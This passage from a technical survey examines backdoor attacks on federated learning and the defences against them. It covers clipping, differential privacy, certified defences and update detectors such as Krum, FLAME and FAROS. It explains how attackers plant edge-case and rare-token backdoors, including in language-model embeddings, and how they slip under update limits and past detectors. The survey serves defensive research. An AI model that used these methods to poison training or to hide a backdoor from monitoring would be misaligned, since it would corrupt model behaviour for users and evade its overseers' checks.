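A backdoor can sometimes be removed without being detected. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody has seen. Their method relies on the correct answers following a simple rule, so that the answers at random inputs determine the answer at any particular input.

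Suppose the correct answer to an input $x$ between 0 and 10 is $2x + 1$, and an attacker has changed the model's answer at 4 from 9 to 50. To find the correct answer without trusting the model at 4, the defender queries it at two random points, say 7 and 9, and gets 15 and 19. A straight line through these answers gives 9 at the point 4. If the attacker has left the model accurate on most inputs, few of the points the defender might pick are corrupted. Repeating the procedure and taking the median protects against the occasional corrupted point.

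The defender picks two random points that lie on a line with the input in question. The number of queries does not grow with $n$, the number of values in each input, and the basic version needs no labelled data, whereas learning a linear rule from scratch takes at least on the order of $n$ examples. However, extending the line magnifies small errors, so the model must be accurate to within $\delta/20n$ on most inputs to guarantee an answer within $\delta$ of the clean one. For 3,072 input values and a $\delta$ of 0.1, the allowed error is less than two millionths.

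Goldwasser and colleagues have similar methods for polynomial rules and for rules that take yes-or-no inputs and can be described by a few Fourier terms, such as shallow decision trees. These methods also require knowing how inputs are distributed. The paper also shows that no method can be secure for every distribution of data.

Rarity does not help the attacker here, because the defender never relies on the model's answer at the target input, whichever input the attacker chooses. This gives the defence an advantage over randomised smoothing, which averages the model's answers over slightly altered copies of the input. Smoothing removes backdoors that depend on small changes, but the Southwest backdoor mislabels a whole category, so the altered copies would probably be labelled "truck" too.

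The obstacle is that the simple rule has to hold for rare inputs as well as common ones, and nobody knows such a rule for telling planes from trucks by their pixels. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary and guarantee only that the answer will be essentially what a clean model would have given. A clean model can still be wrong about an unusual plane.

### What changes when the server sees the updates

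Most of these results concern a defender who receives a finished model. A federated server also sees how the model changes from round to round and, without secure aggregation, each client's update. The server can ignore this extra information, so every defence above remains available to it under the same assumptions, including the voting strategy, the removal methods and Kaneko's reconstruction of triggers. The impossibility results may not carry over, because the extra information could make the problem easy.

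Proposition 1 still holds formally. If one client turns an all-zero model into the 3-SAT network with a single huge update, deciding whether the new model ever differs from zero is as hard as before. But the server doesn't need to decide this, because it can clip or refuse the update without knowing what the update does. Proposition 2 does not apply, because its defender sees only outputs and gradients, while the server can read the weights and see which ones changed.

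The theorem by Pichler and colleagues applies only partly to federated learning. The detector in the theorem can see all the training data, and clients who train in the normal way compute their updates from those data. The updates therefore contain no more information about the poison than the data do, and the impossibility extends to the server if the poisoned examples are scattered evenly among the clients. In an edge-case attack, one or a few clients usually hold them. The theorem treats the training data as a single pool and ignores which client contributed each example, so it does not rule out a server that detects the attack by comparing clients.

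The cryptographic backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues described in 2022 require the attacker to choose the network's design or its initial random weights. In federated averaging the server normally chooses both, so these backdoors are a greater threat when the server is dishonest than when a client is. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to modify any network so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged, which would protect a backdoor from honest training. The modification requires an extra layer, which a client cannot add. Even if a client could add it, honest clients training by plain gradient descent would all return updates of zero, and the server would notice that learning had stopped.

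Christiano and colleagues suggest that access to the training process might defeat obfuscation. In their construction, a defender who had the secret key used to build the backdoored program could detect the trigger easily. They leave open whether such access makes detection feasible in general. In federated learning, the server receives only what the attacker sends, so the key could stay on the attacker's machine.

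With secure aggregation, the server can no longer compare clients and has only the sequence of global models to go on.

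## What limits on update size can and cannot stop

A size limit does not depend on finding the backdoor. Sun and colleagues stopped their attack with a limit, but Wang and colleagues got past one. These results are hard to compare because the two groups used different targets, data and attack schedules. *RoFL* removes most of these differences by testing common and rare inputs with the same networks, clients and limit.

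The limit on update size stopped every attack that lasted a single round, whatever the target, as well as repeated attacks on common inputs. Repeated attacks on rare inputs succeeded, but slowly.

### One limit for common and rare inputs

The researchers took their targets from earlier papers. One attacker took part in each round, making up 3.3 per cent of the participants on the digit task and 2.5 per cent on CIFAR-10.

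| | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Clients (per round) | 3,383 (30) | 100 (40) |
| Network and starting accuracy | LeNet5, 88% | ResNet-20, 80% |
| Common target | Sevens by 30 of the writers, as "1" (310 images) | Green cars as "bird" (30 images) |
| Rare target | Sevens from Swedish church records, as "1" (660 images) | Southwest planes as "truck" (784 images) |
| Size limit | 0.24 to 0.86 | 1.96 to 2.81 |

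Honest updates shrink as the model improves, so a fixed limit that suits the early rounds is too loose later on. The researchers therefore reset the limit during training to 1.5 times the median length of the clients' updates. The median itself would be too tight a limit, because half of the updates are longer. A server that uses secure aggregation cannot measure these lengths, but it can ask clients to report them. As long as fewer than half of the clients lie, the median stays within the range of honest values.

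The attacker knew the limit and had three ways of working within it. The first was projected gradient descent, as in the earlier studies. The second, Neurotoxin, avoids the 5 per cent of weights that change most from round to round and puts the backdoor in the others, where honest clients are less likely to overwrite it. The third, Anticipate, simulates several future rounds of training to find an update that will still work after them. Sun and colleagues had expected this kind of planning to strengthen an attack. With a suitable limit, however, all three methods failed on common targets, with results within ten percentage points of one another.

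Green cars are an odd choice for a common input because CIFAR-10 has few of them, although their resemblance to the dataset's many other cars may matter more than their number. The attacker also had 26 times as many pictures of planes as of green cars, so the CIFAR-10 comparison does not isolate the effect of rarity. The comparison on digits is fairer because both targets are sevens that the attacker wants the model to read as ones.

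### What one round can do

Without a limit on update size, an attacker can insert a backdoor by participating in a single round. The attacker did so by multiplying its update by 30 on digits and by 100 on CIFAR-10. Honest clients almost completely removed the common backdoors within a few rounds, but the rare backdoor on digits lasted for at least 200 rounds.

Under the limit, the same attack failed on both common and rare targets. On digits, the attacker's share of the average could move the model by at most 0.86/30, or about 0.03. This failure is the strongest evidence for size limits, because the attack is the easiest to carry out and, on a rare target, very long-lasting.

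### What repeated attacks can do

When the attacker took part in every round, the limit on update size still kept backdoor accuracy on common targets below 10 per cent throughout training. On rare targets, backdoor accuracy reached 50 per cent after about 75 rounds on digits and 500 on CIFAR-10.

The researchers also tried a more extreme target, pictures of random noise, which are unlike anything honest clients hold. The model learned the attacker's labels for these pictures almost perfectly in under 100 rounds, despite the limit on update size.

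The best-controlled test stamped a small pattern on the common targets. The pictures and the false label were otherwise the same, but the stamped pictures no longer resembled anything in the honest data. Backdoor accuracy under the limit rose by more than 85 percentage points on digits and by 25 on CIFAR-10. A stamped pattern can thus make a common input behave like a rare one, which suggests that the attack's success under the limit depends on whether honest clients hold similar examples, not on whether the input is natural. Tests with artificial triggers are therefore somewhat relevant to edge-case backdoors.

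In the earlier single-pixel experiment by Naseri and colleagues, however, a much looser limit of 3 was enough to suppress the backdoor. A single pixel may change a digit too little to separate it from the honest data. Their attacker also wanted the model to read every digit with that pixel as a zero, which is a broader change than misreading a few hundred sevens.

With enough attackers, the limit fails on common inputs too. On digits, two attackers among 30 clients had almost no effect, but eight pushed backdoor accuracy above 50 per cent. On CIFAR-10, 20 attackers among the 40 clients in a round were needed to do the same. In these tests, attackers who only poisoned their data achieved at least 60 per cent of the backdoor accuracy of those who also manipulated their updates. A size limit therefore removes much of the benefit of controlling the training software but cannot stop clients from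 training normally on false labels.

### How small shifts add up

With a limit of $B$ and $m$ equally weighted clients in a round, one attacker can shift the global model by at most $B/m$. Over $T$ rounds, if every shift points the same way and nothing reverses them, the total is at most

$$\frac{T B}{m}$$

On digits, with 30 clients, 75 rounds and limits between 0.24 and 0.86, this comes to between 0.6 and 2.15. The limit was 1.5 times the median update size, so the total is at most 75 × 1.5/30 = 3.75 typical honest updates. That was enough to make the model misread half of the Swedish sevens.

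In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the server divided the sum of the updates by 100, the total number of clients, instead of by the 40 it had selected, so one attacker could shift the model by at most $B/100$ per round. Over 500 rounds, the total shift is at most about 10 to 14, or 7.5 typical updates.

How much of this shift remains depends on honest training. As a rough model, let $d_t$ be the shift towards the backdoor after round $t$, and suppose that honest clients undo a share $\lambda$ of it in each round. Then

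$$d_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\,d_t + \frac{B}{m}$$

If $\lambda$ is zero, the shift keeps growing. Otherwise it levels off at $B/(\lambda m)$, the point where honest clients undo as much in each round as the attacker adds. With a limit of 0.6 and 30 clients, the attacker adds up to 0.02 per round:

| Share undone per round | Shift after 75 rounds | Highest possible shift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 | No ceiling |
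| 1% | 1.06 | 2.00 |
| 20% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In the single-round attacks, honest clients removed the backdoors on common inputs in a few rounds, so $\lambda$ must be large for those targets. It must be close to zero for the Swedish sevens. Real networks are more complicated, but the model reproduces the main pattern, in which backdoors on common inputs stall early and those on rare inputs keep growing.

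It also shows why tightening the limit doesn't solve the problem. Halving $B$ halves the level at which a backdoor on a common input stalls, but if the input is rare and honest training never corrects it, the attacker just needs twice as many rounds. An attacker that the server keeps selecting can therefore cover, in small steps, the distance that Theorem 1 establishes between the current weights and harmful ones.

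A tighter limit slows learning from honest clients. In *RoFL*, fixed limits of 0.1 on digits and 1.0 on CIFAR-10 were low enough to slow this learning.

### Why networks learn from so few examples

A learning algorithm that ignored isolated examples would resist this attack. *RoFL* uses Vitaly Feldman's work to explain why successful algorithms do not ignore them.

Collections of photographs or text contain many small subpopulations, such as cars seen from unusual angles. Each is rare, but together they make up a significant share of the data. If a subpopulation has only one training example and nothing else in the data indicates the right label, the model can classify similar inputs correctly only by learning that example's label. According to Feldman's theory, models need to memorise such examples to be accurate on such data.

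An attacker exploits the same tendency. If only one client has pictures of Southwest planes, the model gets labels for them from that client alone. The researchers conclude that a size limit cannot stop an attack on rare inputs without also making the model worse at learning from less typical data.

The experiments are consistent with this explanation but do not establish that the network memorised individual pictures. The plane backdoor worked on photographs that the attacker had held back from training, so the network had learned something that Southwest planes have in common, perhaps their paint. The noise pictures also look so different from photographs that a network could learn one label for all of them. The experiments do support the broader point that a network will learn a label for a whole group of inputs from one client.

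### Weights that honest clients leave alone

*Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (Yoo and Kwak, 2022) describes a backdoor that honest training barely undoes. The attack targets language models, which store a vector of numbers, called an embedding, for each word or word fragment. Its triggers are rare fragments such as "cf" and "mn". The attacker trains the model normally on its main task, then changes only the triggers' embeddings until the model gives the attacker's label to any text containing a trigger. Honest clients almost never train on text containing these fragments, so their updates to those embeddings are close to zero.

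In the main experiments, ten of 100 clients took part in each round. When the model sorted news posts into 20 topics, 1 per cent of clients were attackers. Yoo and Kwak found that 0.5 was the tightest limit on update size that left accuracy on ordinary text intact. This limit disrupted the backdoor slightly during training, but final backdoor accuracy was nearly the same as without a limit. Adding weak noise did no better. Backdoor accuracy was still about 75 per cent at a noise level that noticeably harmed the main task.

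The attacker's choice of which weights to change mattered, as well as the rarity of the trigger. When an attacker used the same trigger words but let training change every weight, the update was large and clipping greatly weakened the backdoor. Yoo and Kwak strengthened their attack by training the trigger vectors against several recent versions of the global model at once, so that the vectors would keep working as the other weights changed. This raised final backdoor accuracy on the news task by 3 to 10 percentage points, depending on how the data were split.

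This backdoor is only partly comparable to edge-case backdoors because someone has to insert "cf" into a text to trigger it, as Yoo and Kwak point out when they contrast their work with attacks on natural data. An attacker could try the same method on a rare name, but many language models split unfamiliar names into fragments that also occur in common words, which honest clients do update.

The server can stop the attack by taking the median of the clients' changes to each weight instead of the mean. A single large change to a vector then has no effect if no other client changes that vector. Yoo and Kwak found that this worked until attackers controlled about 20 per cent of clients, though training took four to five times as long. The median would also discard the change from an honest client who is the only one to use a word.

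### Enforcing a limit on hidden updates

Sun and colleagues had left open how a server could enforce a limit on updates it cannot read. *RoFL* proposes a protocol in which each client sends its masked update with a zero-knowledge proof that the update is within the limit. The proof does not reveal the update's contents, and the server discards any update whose proof fails. *RoFL* tests the protocol on models with up to 818,000 weights.

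The protocol can also limit the change to each weight instead of the total length of the update. In tests, such limits stopped attacks on common inputs about as well as limits on total length. They also let the server save work by checking only a random sample of the weights. The researchers assume that a harmful update breaks the limit on at least 0.5 per cent of weights, since even attackers who tried to break it on as few as possible needed more than 2 per cent. The server has to check about 3,700 weights in a large model to have at most a one in 100 million chance of missing such an update.

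The tests behind this assumption used common inputs, so it might not hold for the rare-word attack. In DistilBERT, the model used in the news experiment, the vectors for three words contain 2,304 of roughly 66 million weights, or 0.0035 per cent. If an attacker broke the limit only in those weights, a sample of 3,700 weights would include at least one of them about 12 per cent of the time. Checking every weight would detect the violation but require more computation.

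### What differential privacy guarantees

The weak noise in these experiments was too small to guarantee anything. Stronger noise can provide a guarantee that does not depend on how the attacker behaves. A training procedure $M$ has user-level $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if, for any two groups of clients $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one client, and any set $S$ of possible resulting models,

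$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Let $S$ be the set of models that label Southwest planes as trucks, and take $\delta$ as zero for simplicity. Adding one attacker can multiply the probability of getting such a model by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. Each further attacker can multiply it by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ again, so $k$ attackers can multiply it by at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$. A small positive $\delta$ adds a little more to this bound with each attacker.

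The guarantee weakens very quickly as the number of attackers grows. Suppose honest training has a one in 1,000 chance of producing a model with this fault. With $\varepsilon = 3$, one attacker can raise the chance to at most 2 per cent and two can raise it to at most 40 per cent. With three, the bound exceeds 100 per cent and so guarantees nothing. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, even ten attackers could raise the chance to at most 0.27 per cent, but that requires far more noise.

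The definition treats false and true labels alike. Suppose a single honest client holds correctly labelled pictures of a rare object, which the model would otherwise have a one in 1,000 chance of learning to recognise. That client, too, can raise the chance to at most 2 per cent. The model can still learn common patterns despite the noise, because many clients supply them. The guarantee limits how much the model can learn from data that only a few clients hold, so clients with unusual data lose more accuracy.

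### What noise achieved in practice

Naseri and colleagues measured how central and local differential privacy affect two backdoors with no added trigger. One made a CIFAR-10 classifier label red cars as cats, with ten of 100 clients taking part in each round. The other used the set of three sentences about London in a next-word model. One attacker took part in every round. In central differential privacy, the server clips the updates and adds noise. In local differential privacy, each client adds noise during its own training, which protects single records but not the client as a whole.

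| Defence | Red cars: backdoor accuracy | Red cars: main accuracy | London: backdoor accuracy | London: main accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 84% | 78–83% | About 20% |
| Limit of 10 | 26% | Unchanged | 60–70% | 20% |
| Limit of 10 and weak noise | 14% | Little changed | 55–60% | 17% |
| Central privacy | 8% ($\varepsilon = 2.8$) | 78% | 39–50% ($\varepsilon = 1.2$) | 16% |
| Local privacy | 10% ($\varepsilon = 2.5$) | 67% | 43–55% ($\varepsilon = 1.7$) | 15% |

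Central privacy did best on both tasks, but on the London sentences the backdoor still worked about four times in ten or more, and the model lost a fifth of its accuracy. The loss was larger in an experiment on classifying tweets as positive or negative, where the trigger was the added phrase "I feel great". Central privacy with $\varepsilon = 2.2$ reduced backdoor accuracy from 95 to 15 per cent, but it also reduced main accuracy from about 80 to 55 per cent, hardly better than guessing.

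The formal guarantee explains little of these results. With $\varepsilon = 6$, backdoor accuracy on red cars was 48 per cent, higher than with the plain limit of 10, which offers no privacy guarantee. In a separate test, ten of the 100 CIFAR-10 clients were attackers and every client took part in every round. Central privacy with $\varepsilon = 2.8$ cut backdoor accuracy from 58 to 30 per cent. For ten attackers, that $\varepsilon$ guarantees only a factor of $e^{28}$, more than a trillion, which is too loose to explain the improvement. The clipping and the noise evidently make the attack harder in ways that the worst-case formula does not capture.

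Another weakness of local privacy is that the attacker's own software adds the noise, so the attacker can leave it out. When attackers did this and honest clients still added noise, the backdoor worked better than with no defence, presumably because the noise made honest updates less effective at correcting it.

### A certificate for backdoored models

Noise can also support a guarantee about individual predictions. *CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a server that clips the weights of the whole global model in each round, rather than the separate updates, and then adds noise. After training, the server makes 1,000 noisy copies of the model and combines their predictions for each input by vote. For some inputs, it can then certify that the prediction is the same as it would have been if the attackers' data had been clean.

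The certificate holds for changes to the training examples up to a certain size $r$. With one attacker, who attacks in a single round,

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{L\,a}\sqrt{\frac{-\ln\left(1 - (\sqrt{p_A} - \sqrt{p_B})^2\right)}{2\,c}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the amount of noise in the attack round, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the vote shares of the two leading answers, adjusted for sampling error. $L$ measures how strongly a change in an example affects training. The attacker's strength $a$ is the product of its weight in the average, scaling factor, number of training steps, learning rate and share of poisoned examples. $c$ is at most 1 and shrinks with each clean round after the attack, so in theory the certificate grows without limit as clean training continues.

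In practice $c$ hardly shrinks. Each round multiplies it by a factor that depends on the ratio of the clipping limit to the noise. That ratio is over 200 in the paper's main settings for handwritten digits, which puts the factor so close to 1 that no realistic number of rounds makes a difference. Xie and colleagues noticed that longer training did not enlarge the certificate and attributed this to numerical issues.

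In theory, the certificate can cover an edge-case attack. It allows changes to an example's label as well as its contents, and Xie and colleagues say that an edge-case attack can be treated as replacing whole examples. They did not test this. Their experiments added a pattern of size 0.1, and they worked out $L$ only for changes to the input that leave the label unchanged.

With the paper's default settings for digits, $r$ is only about 2 even if all 1,000 copies agree. Two images of digits whose grey values differ by 0.3 at every pixel are 8.4 apart, so replacing ordinary digits with Swedish ones would probably fall well outside the certificate. The theory also assumes a convex loss, which rules out most neural networks, and the experiments used logistic regression. Xie and colleagues suggest extending the proof to repeated attacks by applying it to each attack in turn. The bounds would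 then accumulate, as the attacker's shifts do.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent work offers little direct evidence on edge-case backdoors. *Color Matters* (2026) points out that researchers still test most defences against a narrow range of fixed triggers. Some attack results are also unreliable. Dao and colleagues found that the published code for A3FL, an attack that optimises its own trigger pattern, let poisoned images take values that no real image can have. When they fixed the error, the attack became much less effective.

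In *BackDFL*, Bouchiha, Blanc and Han (2026) tested clipping and weak noise against artificial triggers, with 15 per cent of clients malicious. Their test with a central server used the Neurotoxin attack on a model that recognises physical activities from phone sensors. Clipping and weak noise both left the model vulnerable, while FLAME and a version of Krum held the attack's success to about 20 per cent. In networks without a server, where clients exchange models directly, the strongest attack, which learns its own trigger pattern, succeeded on 75 to 84 per cent of images despite clipping. On CIFAR-10, that attack succeeded at least two-thirds of the time against all 13 defences, so clipping was not unusually weak in this case.

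*DOPA* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested one attacker among 100 clients, which the server would select only five times in 50 rounds on average. The attacker simulated the training of several clients on its own machine and optimised a trigger pattern that worked on all the resulting models. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded every time with an update-size limit of 1.0 or with weak noise, and 91 per cent of the time with a limit of 0.1.

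The attack in that last result probably succeeded mostly because of its optimised pattern, so the result may not show that clipping is useless against an attacker with very little access. With ten clients of equal weight in a round, five updates of length 0.1 can shift the model by at most 5 × 0.1/10 = 0.05, and an optimised pattern can fool even a model that nobody has poisoned, as adversarial examples do. An edge-case attacker cannot redesign a Southwest plane to suit the model, so the backdoor has to come from changes to the weights.

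## Can a server tell attackers from honest clients with unusual data?

A limit on the size of updates does not stop an attacker who makes small harmful changes over many rounds, so the server might also compare the updates and reject suspicious ones. This requires reading individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. The server must also distinguish an attacker who labels Southwest planes "truck" from an honest client with unusual pictures. Older rules measure only how far an update is from the others and tend to reject both clients. Newer detectors take finer measurements, but their designers have rarely tested them on honest clients who hold the rare inputs.

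### Keeping the updates that agree

Krum relies on honest updates lying close together. Suppose $m$ clients take part in a round and at most $f$ are attackers. The server scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its $m - f - 2$ nearest neighbours, then adopts the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. Multi-Krum uses the same scores but averages several of the best updates, $m - f$ of them in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. Fenaux, Wang and colleagues note in *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) that Krum requires $m$ to be greater than $2f + 2$, so the server needs at least five clients to guard against one attacker.

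Suppose five clients train a model with two weights. Ordinary pictures affect only the first weight, and pictures of rare planes affect the second. Client D is honest and has many pictures of rare planes with correct labels. Client E, an attacker, has the same kind of pictures with false labels and has kept the norm of its update small.

| Client | Update | Krum score (two nearest neighbours) |
|---|---|---|
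| A, ordinary | (1, 0) | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| B, ordinary | (2, 0) | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| C, ordinary | (3, 0) | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| D, honest with unusual data | (2, 4) | 16 + 17 = 33 |
| E, attacker | (2, −2) | 4 + 5 = 9 |

Krum adopts B's update, so the model learns nothing about rare planes from any client. Multi-Krum drops D, the worst of the five, and averages the other four to get (2, −0.5). The plain average would have been (2, 0.4). By excluding the honest client and keeping the attacker, Multi-Krum turns a small step towards the right label into a step towards the wrong one.

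A method called RFA keeps every client's update and combines them using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. The plain average minimises the total squared distance, which gives distant updates a strong pull. Under the geometric median, every client pulls equally hard, however far away its update is. In the example, D pulls the second weight up, E pulls it down, and the result is (2, 0). It would still be (2, 0) if D had sent (2, 400).

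RFA finds this point by repeated averaging. It starts from a guess, such as the plain average, weights each update in inverse proportion to its distance from that guess, and averages again. Starting from (2, 0.4), one step lowers the second value to 0.055. Because each step is only a weighted average, clients could in principle calculate their own weights and send masked updates, so RFA might be compatible with secure aggregation. However, a dishonest client could then report a false weight. Krum uses the distance between every pair of updates, so the server needs access to each individual update.

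### Which attacks got through

When Wang and colleagues tested these rules, attacks that relied on poisoned data alone failed against Krum and, except on the tweets, against Multi-Krum. RFA slowed these attacks but didn't stop them. Attacks that kept the attacker's model within a set distance of the global model during training succeeded against all three rules.

On CIFAR-10, a radius of 2 was small enough to get past clipping, but the other rules rejected updates of that length, so the attackers needed a smaller ball. The researchers found by trial that the attack worked best when the radius started at 0.5 or 1.5 and shrank by 0.2 per cent each round. A real attacker would have to do similar tuning, though it receives the new global model whenever the server selects it and can check whether the backdoor is working.

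When Krum selects an attacker's update, it strengthens the attack, because the server adopts that client's model outright instead of averaging it with the others. With ten equally weighted clients, plain averaging reduces an attacker's update of length 2 to a shift of 0.2, while an update of length 0.5 that Krum selects shifts the model by the full 0.5. The attacker gets the effect of model replacement without scaling its update or knowing how much data the other clients have, so Wang and colleagues saw no need to test the scaled attack against Krum.

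Dao and colleagues later tested the same rules on edge-case data poisoning. Attackers made up 10 per cent of all clients, and the server picked participants at random. The figures below are average backdoor accuracies over the last 30 rounds of a 300-round attack.

| Rule | CIFAR-10 | Handwriting, by writer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 46.6% | 91.6% |
| Krum | 32.5% | 96.5% |
| RFA | 54.0% | 96.5% |
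| Robust learning rate | 2.8% | 0.0% |

Krum helped a little on photographs and not at all on handwriting. Multi-Krum reached 35.4 per cent on CIFAR-10, even though the researchers told it how many attackers were present in each round. (Their text says that it brought the edge-case attack below 20 per cent, which their own table contradicts.)

The robust learning rate looks far better. For each weight, this rule checks whether enough clients agree on the direction of change and, if they do not, moves the weight the opposite way. Backdoor accuracy on CIFAR-10 was low on average but somewhat unstable, peaking at 100 per cent. The rule also hampers learning from data that only a few clients have. In tests by Xu and colleagues without any attack, it reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.9 to 79.8 per cent. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes and so fewer examples of each, accuracy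 fell from 71.1 to 45.6 per cent.

### The honest clients that Krum leaves out

Wang and colleagues suspected that Krum and Multi-Krum stop attackers by rejecting anything unfamiliar. To check, they divided the Southwest pictures among the attacker and ten honest clients, had the honest clients label theirs correctly, and counted how often each rule accepted each client.

Krum never selected any of the eleven clients. It picks only one client per round, so if it picked at random, it would select a given client among 200 about once in 200 rounds, but one of the ten honest clients in this group about once in 20. Over a few hundred rounds, it is very unlikely that Krum missed all ten by chance.

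Multi-Krum occasionally accepted honest clients with Southwest pictures, but only when several of them appeared in the same round, so that their updates were near neighbours. If ten of 200 clients have such pictures and the server picks ten clients at random each round, two or more of them will appear together in only about 8 per cent of rounds. An attacker with several clients can get them accepted more easily, because it can make them send matching updates.

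The second experiment measured the effect on the model. The researchers divided CIFAR-10 evenly at random among 90 clients, all of which took part in every round. One honest client received 588 extra pictures of planes from another airline, WOW, correctly labelled "airplane". An attacker poisoned its data with falsely labelled pictures of Southwest planes for 50 rounds in a row.

To measure fairness they used the accuracy-parity ratio. If $p_i$ is the model's accuracy on client $i$'s data, then

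$$\text{AP ratio} = \frac{\min_i p_i}{\max_i p_i}$$

The ratio is 1 if the model is equally accurate for every client and 0 if it gets everything wrong for at least one client. Here each client had about 556 ordinary pictures, so more than half of the unusual client's pictures showed WOW planes. A model that got 80 per cent of ordinary pictures right and every WOW plane wrong would be 39 per cent accurate for that client, giving a ratio of about 0.49.

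Krum blocked the backdoor, but it also rejected the client with the WOW planes. The model recognised those planes poorly, and the ratio was low. Without a defence, the ratio was higher, but the backdoor succeeded.

The experiment shows the conflict clearly, though in an extreme case. The WOW client trained on about twice as many pictures as any other client, and Wang and colleagues found elsewhere that clients with more data send longer updates. Krum may therefore have rejected this client partly because of how much data it had, not only because of what the data contained. The ratio also depends on two clients, the best served and the worst served, so a model that is equally bad for every client scores a perfect 1.

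Rejecting honest clients with unusual data also weakens security, because they hold the data that would correct the backdoor. If the server always excludes them, the attacker's target inputs stay as rare in training as if these clients had never joined. Including a few of them may not be enough, however. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the backdoor was still fairly strong when honest clients held half of the rare examples.

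Adding weak noise to the averaged model treats every client's update alike, but its effects were also uneven. Wang and colleagues tested it with honest clients holding some of the Southwest planes. Enough noise suppressed the backdoor but also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 as a whole and on its ordinary airplanes. Accuracy on Southwest planes fell further than either as the noise increased. The ball-constrained attacks had survived weak noise in the paper's main experiments, and the honest clients with correctly labelled planes may explain part of the difference.

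### How an attacker might differ from an honest minority

Designers of newer defences can reply that distance is a crude measure. An honest client and an attacker may have the same rare pictures, but they train the model to give different answers, and this should make their updates detectably different.

A good detector might catch an attacker without rejecting honest clients who have unusual data, because the attacker has to reverse an answer the model already gets right. Training on a picture changes a standard classifier's output for each class in proportion to the gap between the model's probability for that class and the label's, which is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. Suppose the model gives a picture of a Southwest plane a 90 per cent chance of being an airplane and a 2 per cent chance of being a truck. An honest client labels it "airplane", so the gap for that class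 is only 0.1. An attacker labels it "truck", so the gaps are 0.9 for "airplane" and 0.98 for "truck", and training pushes the "airplane" output down instead of up.

This works only where the model already recognises the rare input. The model trained under Krum did badly on WOW planes. If it gave such a plane a 10 per cent chance of being an airplane, the honest client's gap would be 0.9, as large as the attacker's. The server would then receive a large change from one client that no other client supported, and could not tell from the size of the change whether the label was true.

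Backdoored models may also respond with unusually little variation. *Defending the Edge* (Obioma, Sun and Mustafa, 2025) argues that this happens because an attacker needs its backdoor to work reliably in every round. The paper's detector runs 64 pictures held by the server through each client's model and flags models whose internal responses vary little and which resemble one another, as well as models with inflated weights. With this detector, backdoor accuracy averaged about 1.67 per cent across different kinds of attack. However, an honest client whose data is very uniform, such as hundreds of pictures of one airline, might also produce a model with little variation.

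### Comparing directions

FLAME calculates the angle between every pair of clients' models, groups the models that point in similar directions, and rejects those outside the main group. In the five-client example, the attacker's update is 45 degrees from the ordinary ones and the update from the honest client with unusual data is 63 degrees from them, so a direction test would reject that honest client first, as the distance test did.

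FLAME did well against the Southwest backdoor in its designers' own tests, but much worse when Dao and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10. It caught only 7 per cent of the malicious updates, and backdoor accuracy was 58.0 per cent, higher than with no defence. Only 2.6 per cent of the updates it rejected in rounds with an attacker were malicious.

Rejecting updates at random would have done better than FLAME. Ten of the 100 clients were attackers, and each round used ten clients. Rounds with at least one attacker had about 1.5 on average, so about 15 per cent of random rejections in those rounds would have been correct. The attackers made no special effort to evade FLAME, but the honest clients' data differed so much that they looked more suspicious than the attackers.

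In BackdoorIndicator, which Li and Dai proposed in 2024, the server first trains the global model to give chosen labels to some pictures unrelated to the task. Ordinary local training tends to erase this behaviour, while planting a backdoor tends to preserve it, so the server checks which of the returned models still give the chosen labels. Dao and colleagues found that the method caught 99.2 per cent of the edge-case attackers and reduced backdoor accuracy to 24.4 per cent, but only 13.6 per cent of the updates it rejected were malicious. Rejecting every update in those rounds would have caught all the attackers, with about 15 per cent of rejections correct, so BackdoorIndicator was evidently rejecting nearly every client.

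Both methods need each client's individual update. Dao and colleagues count false alarms across all honest clients, so their figures do not measure how often either detector wrongly flags honest clients with correctly labelled rare inputs.

### FAROS

The best recent figures on edge-case backdoors come from Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FAROS*. Their defence also compares directions, but it first exaggerates the differences between updates and then measures them from a group of clients instead of from a single one. In each round the server

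1. normalises the updates and measures $D$, the variance of their angular distances from the average update;
2. raises the size of every entry to a power $\varphi$, keeping its sign;
3. finds the core group, the clients with the smallest total angular distance to all the others, and averages their scaled updates;
4. keeps a fixed number of clients closest to that average and combines their original updates.

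The power depends on how much the clients disagree:

$$\varphi = 1 + (\varphi_{\max} - 1)\,e^{-kD}$$

where $k$ sets how quickly the power falls. If the updates nearly agree, $\varphi$ is close to its maximum, and small differences become visible. With a power of 2, entries of 0.9 and 0.3 become 0.81 and 0.09, so their ratio grows from 3 to 9. If the updates disagree widely, $\varphi$ falls towards 1 and leaves them almost unchanged, which should spare honest clients with varied data.

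Hu and colleagues tested the ball-constrained edge-case attack with 200 clients, 20 per round, and data that differed between clients.

| Defence | CIFAR-10: backdoor accuracy | CIFAR-10: main accuracy | Digits: backdoor accuracy | Digits: main accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.65% | 88.17% | 88.37% | 99.11% |
| Multi-Krum | 56.71% | 85.91% | 29.97% | 97.41% |
| Weak noise | 15.75% | 72.11% | 85.02% | 98.65% |
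| FAROS | 2.67% | 85.87% | 3.78% | 98.83% |

The exact figures are uncertain. The paper's text gives 4.67 and 5.78 per cent for the two FAROS results, and a separate test of FAROS's components gives 4.42 or 5.42 per cent on CIFAR-10. FAROS did much better than Multi-Krum by any of these figures.

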